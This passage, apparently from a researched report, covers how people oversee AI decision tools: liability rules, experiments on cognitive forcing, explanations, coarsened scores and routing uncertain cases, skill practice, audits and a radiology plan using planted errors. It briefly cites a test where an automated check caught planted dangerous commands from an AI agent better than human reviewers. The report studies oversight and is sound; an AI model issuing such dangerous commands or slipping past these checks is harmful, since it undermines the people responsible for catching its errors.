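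Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. The researchers also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians, too, rated a nonstandard dose as less reasonable when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. However, the differences in both countries were small, and participants rated decisions on a scale, which is not the same as finding a doctor liable.

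Some remedies look promising. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist, which suggests that some had assumed the AI was nearly always right. In a follow-up to Bernstein's experiment, described in AJMC (2026), mock jurors were also more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. It is not known whether this would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses something.

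In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for a broader solution, with laws that would shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Moving some liability to the companies would make it safer for doctors to use their own judgement. But a shield that covered every error involving an AI would also protect a doctor who approved its reports without looking at the scans.

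## Which working arrangements protect both decisions and skill?

Employers who want good oversight must decide when overseers see the AI's answer, which cases they check and how often they work without the AI. Researchers have tested whether several of these arrangements improve decisions, but they have rarely then tested the same people without the AI. Only one of the experiments described below did both, and it took each participant about 15 minutes.

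| Arrangement | Decisions, compared with ordinary AI advice | Skill, compared with ordinary AI advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer thinks before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed results | No clear gain in one short experiment | Users dislike it |
| AI compares its choice with a likely mistake | No change | Gain in one short experiment | Needs data on people's mistakes |
| AI shows evidence that is quick to check | Better in some experiments | Untested | More to read |
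| AI gives a yes or no instead of a score | Better in one experiment | Untested | Hides information |
| Only uncertain cases go to people | Better in two experiments | Untested | Nobody sees confident errors |
| Regular work without the AI | Worse on those cases if the AI is better | Plausible, but untested in overseers | Time, or risk to patients |
| Breaks, rotation and separate roles | Largely untested with AI | Untested | Staff time |

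### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of cognitive forcing, which makes overseers think first, in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

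When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing procedure chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Over all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as when people saw the suggestion at once (56%). The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the improvement on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Participants probably lost most of that gain by rejecting more of the AI's right suggestions. This trade-off is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

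Participants found the forcing procedures more complex. When the advice was wrong, they tended to perform best with the designs they liked least. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the people who clearly benefited were those who enjoy demanding thought.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial either.

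Answering first also produces a record of unaided judgement in every case. A hospital could collect these records from live cases while every patient still benefited from the AI. Some doctors might answer carelessly because they know the AI's answer is coming, so the records would need checking against a proper test.

### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more when an AI explains why its recommendation is better than the option most people would have chosen. For example, if most people would have chosen resistance training for a retired woman, an AI that recommends pilates would explain why pilates suits her better, instead of giving the usual explanation of why pilates suits her.

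In one study, 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. They did five cases alone, then 14 with or without an AI, then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14 cases.

| What participants saw in the 14 cases | Right in those cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| The AI's choice and its reasons | 58% | 58% | 39% |
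| The AI's choice compared with a popular one | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| The AI's choice compared with their own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the comparison with a popular choice scored eight points higher when working alone than people who saw ordinary reasons, and their decisions with the AI were about as good. The comparison built skill, but people who saw it followed the AI's wrong advice just as often. Every group did worse than the AI alone, which was right 71% of the time.

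Participants who had to answer first felt less competent and less free than those who saw the popular choice. Their score of 43% did not differ significantly from the scores of the other two groups with AI. Across the groups with AI, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so an employer could not choose between these designs by asking staff which one taught them most.

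The participants were beginners learning an unfamiliar task, so the result is only weak evidence of whether an experienced radiologist would keep an existing skill. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI but did not apply that rule to the group without it. This may exaggerate the gains over having no AI, though it should matter less for comparisons between the AI designs.

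### Showing evidence that is quick to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people for *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. How much people relied on the AI's wrong answers depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on what people stood to gain by being right. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

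For example, an AI might tell a caseworker that a claimant earns too much to qualify for a benefit. If it also shows the payslip, the caseworker can check the earnings in seconds. Five paragraphs of reasoning could take longer to check than the file, so a busy caseworker will probably skim them and agree. This would help explain why quotations helped the fact-checkers described earlier, at least until they had practised, while the AI's full reasoning misled them.

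Another option is to show people only part of the explanation, so that they have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this made people rely less on wrong suggestions when they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. *AI Watchdog* adds that partial solutions have worked better than no explanation but less well than complete ones. Completing an explanation might also give people practice, but neither source reports testing this.

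### A yes or no instead of a score

People sometimes make better decisions when they know less about the AI's assessment. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment completed by 149 of the 150 loan specialists recruited. Each judged 50 real loan applications from past customers, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

The specialists were right 68% of the time without AI and 70% when they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. When they saw only whether that estimate was above 50%, they were right 74% of the time. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate, or around three seconds per application.

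The specialists gave the AI too little weight. If its estimate was 55%, a specialist with slight doubts about the applicant might refuse the loan. But a message that the estimate is above 50% covers every applicant from 51% to 100%, so it sounds more encouraging than 55%. The specialist is then more likely to approve, which is the better choice. With cut-offs of 30% or 70% instead of 50%, the specialists did no better than with no AI.

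This arrangement improved decisions by getting people to agree with the AI, which was the right aim because the specialists knew nothing about the applicants that the AI didn't. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. A lender who had to keep a person in charge would benefit from the simpler message, but a lender who was free to automate would do better still by letting the AI decide. But a doctor who has examined the patient could find the difference between 51% and 99% very useful, and hiding it might do harm.

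Given a choice, 69 specialists preferred the full estimate, 45 preferred a yes or no, and 35 preferred no AI at all. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not measure skill. A plain yes or no might give specialists less to think about, or it might make them study the application more closely.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, an employer can automate the confident cases and send the rest to people. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and 40 of its 50 errors fall among the 200 cases where it is least confident. Overseers who correct 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs would raise the number right to about 970 by checking every case. If they were equally accurate on the uncertain cases, checking only those 200 would raise it to about 972 with a fifth of the work. Errors would also make up 20% of the cases they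 checked instead of 5%, which should make it easier to stay alert.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this arrangement. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added almost nothing to accuracy. If people judge the uncertain cases about as well without the AI's answer, an employer can withhold it and give them regular unaided practice with little loss of accuracy. This could help preserve their skill, but nobody has tested whether it does. A doctor who sees only difficult scans might lose the sense of what a normal one looks like, and a trainee might have no easy scans to start with.

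The arrangement fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because nobody sees those cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz game in which 23 human experts worked with AI agents. When the experts and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance as a guide to whether the AI was right. Employers should therefore test the AI's confidence on their own cases before relying on it.

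*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely release an AI's answers unchecked. In a simplified version of the calculation, if experts check 300 randomly chosen answers from the confident group and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks with no errors.

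### Regular work without the AI

The most obvious way to keep a skill is to use it, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers between doing the task with AI and doing it without. Haslbeck and Hörmann's results for pilots support regular practice, but the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to practise.

Doing some work without AI may not be enough to protect skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell even though the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. It is uncertain whether AI caused the fall.

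Practice may work better if people treat it as practice and find out straight away whether they were right. It should also cover the skills that fade. An hour of diagnosing faults might have helped the airline pilots in the simulator more than an extra hour of routine flying. Practising on live cases puts patients at risk, while other practice takes up staff time.

### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

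Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the job itself. Employers could enforce breaks, move people between tasks and divide long periods of oversight into shifts. They could also ensure that nobody benefits from an action they approve, and stop rewarding people for sheer volume. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such measures work even when an overseer's judgement is failing, because a scheduled break doesn't depend on the overseer noticing that they are tired.

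The paper lists proposals but does not test them. Breaks have the best indirect support, because attention declined over time in both older monitoring experiments and Anthropic's test.

Rotating overseers every half hour could leave nobody who understands the work. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, someone who takes over a coding agent halfway through a long task needs time to understand what it has done.

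Unlike a programmer who wants to finish a project, an independent reviewer has no reason to approve whatever the agent proposes. But the independent reviewer no longer writes software, and may lose the skill sooner. Having the same people alternate between programming and reviewing each other's agents might solve both problems, though they would need time to learn each other's projects.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what would help them. In four workshops, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything by hand but soon found they didn't have enough time, and many felt frustrated or useless.

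They then designed tools to keep themselves from slipping back into grading. Their designs grouped students who had narrowly failed, sorted answers by the AI's confidence and removed the "accept" button from individual tests. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, which a participant said would be "extremely motivating". Others wanted a friendly, human-like AI co-worker, although Faas and colleagues warn that this could make overseers more biased.

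The researchers turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, but did not test how any of them affects accuracy or skill. The standards of decision quality and skill may conflict here, because regrading every answer is a poor use of an overseer's time but is also how a teacher stays good at grading. A tool that stops teachers from regrading every answer should probably come with some other form of practice.

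### When to do without an individual checker

An organisation can also stop asking a person to check each output and rely on automated checks, audits or reviews of overall results. Gaube and colleagues describe a framework that adds this kind of oversight to the radiologist's work. Software records diagnoses for later audit, a senior radiologist reviews them, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's accuracy. In some jobs, such oversight could replace the individual check.

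Replacing human checkers with automation is the better choice when tests show that the checkers make results worse, single errors do little harm or can be reversed, and an audit can soon establish the right answers. It also suits work that arrives too fast for anyone to read. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, so a company that could use only one should choose the automated check.

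Audits can reveal a decline in an AI's accuracy that individual checkers would miss. Suppose an AI is normally wrong in 2% of cases. A yearly audit of 500 random cases would find about 10 errors, or about 20 if the error rate had doubled. If the organisation investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will detect a doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about one year in 20.

But the audit comes too late for anyone harmed before it. When one mistake can kill someone, it is therefore a poor substitute for a checker who catches a useful share of such mistakes. It also cannot replace a person who is there to give someone a hearing.

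Relying on audits still requires skilled people, because somebody has to know the right answers. If auditors judge each case before they see the AI's answer, they get unaided practice as part of their job. This could keep a few people highly skilled with less effort than keeping everyone in practice, but they would be too few to do all the work if the AI failed.

### A plan for one hospital department

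Suppose ten radiologists each read 200 head scans a month, at about four minutes per scan, and their hospital is about to buy software that marks possible bleeds. A missed bleed can be fatal, so the radiologists will still check every scan. No hospital has tested the following plan as a whole. Its numbers come from ordinary sample-size calculations, and the department should adjust them to its own error rates.

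For three months before the launch, the department runs the software on all 6,000 scans without showing anyone the results. It then compares the results with the eventual diagnoses to learn how accurate the software is, which scans it gets wrong and whether its confidence predicts its accuracy. Each radiologist also takes a test of 40 past scans with known outcomes. The department records reading times, bleeds discovered late, and patients' ages and reasons for being scanned. Without these records, it might later mistake a change in its patients for a change in its doctors' performance, as may have happened in Poland.

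After the launch, radiologists use the software for every current patient, and any practice without it uses past scans. Radiologists who practise read 20 past scans a month and see the right answer after each one. These scans include many normal ones as well as the kinds the software tends to get wrong. Since nobody knows whether this practice works, the department picks five radiologists at random to start at once, and the other five start a year later. Trainees instead record their own reading of every current patient's scan before seeing the software's reading, and a senior radiologist checks the result.

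Every six months, each radiologist also gets 20 disguised past scans mixed in with the live ones. The software appears to have cleared all 20. Ten are planted errors that contain a bleed. The other ten contain something harmless that looks like blood, so the software is right to clear them. The hospital's computer system keeps all 20 reports out of patients' records. The hospital could at the same time record measures of the kind *The extended hollowed mind* proposes, such as the time people spend verifying an AI's output.

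Across the department, that makes 100 planted errors every six months, or less than 1% of the scans people read. With that many, the department would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. To detect a fall to 50% as reliably, it would need nearly 400 planted errors. Ten errors are far too few to judge one radiologist, so the department reports only group results.

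The radiologists also repeat the 40-scan test every six months, using new scans of similar difficulty. Together, the two measures help identify what has gone wrong.

| Planted errors caught | Test without the software | Likely explanation | What the department does |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | No sign of a problem | Carries on |
| Fewer | About the same | Inattention, or too much trust in the software | Shortens sessions and tries showing the software's result later |
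| Fewer | Worse | Lost skill | Starts practice for everyone and adds a second reader until scores recover |
| About the same | Worse | Radiologists have adapted to the software but are a weaker backup | Trains enough people to cope with a breakdown |

Two other results should change the plan. If an audit of 500 of the software's outputs finds many more errors than before the launch, the department switches the software off until the developer explains why. If the five radiologists who practised do no better after a year, relative to their own earlier scores, than the five who didn't, the department changes the practice or drops it. With just five people in each group, it should act only on a large difference.

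The department should also decide in advance when checking would stop being worthwhile. Suppose 1% of the software's all-clears are wrong, and radiologists catch 60% of those but wrongly reject 3% of the correct ones. In every 1,000 all-clears, they find six bleeds and raise about 30 false alarms, which is easily worth it. If they found only one bleed for every 100 false alarms, it might be better to audit only a sample of the all-clears in which the software was most confident.

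In the first year, the practice, tests, disguised scans and audits would take about 113 hours every six months, or 14% of the time the department spends reading patients' scans. The department can't count on the software to save that time, because the American radiologists described earlier took slightly longer per case when they had AI. If the hospital will pay for only part of the plan, the department should start with the pre-launch measurements, since it can't collect them later.
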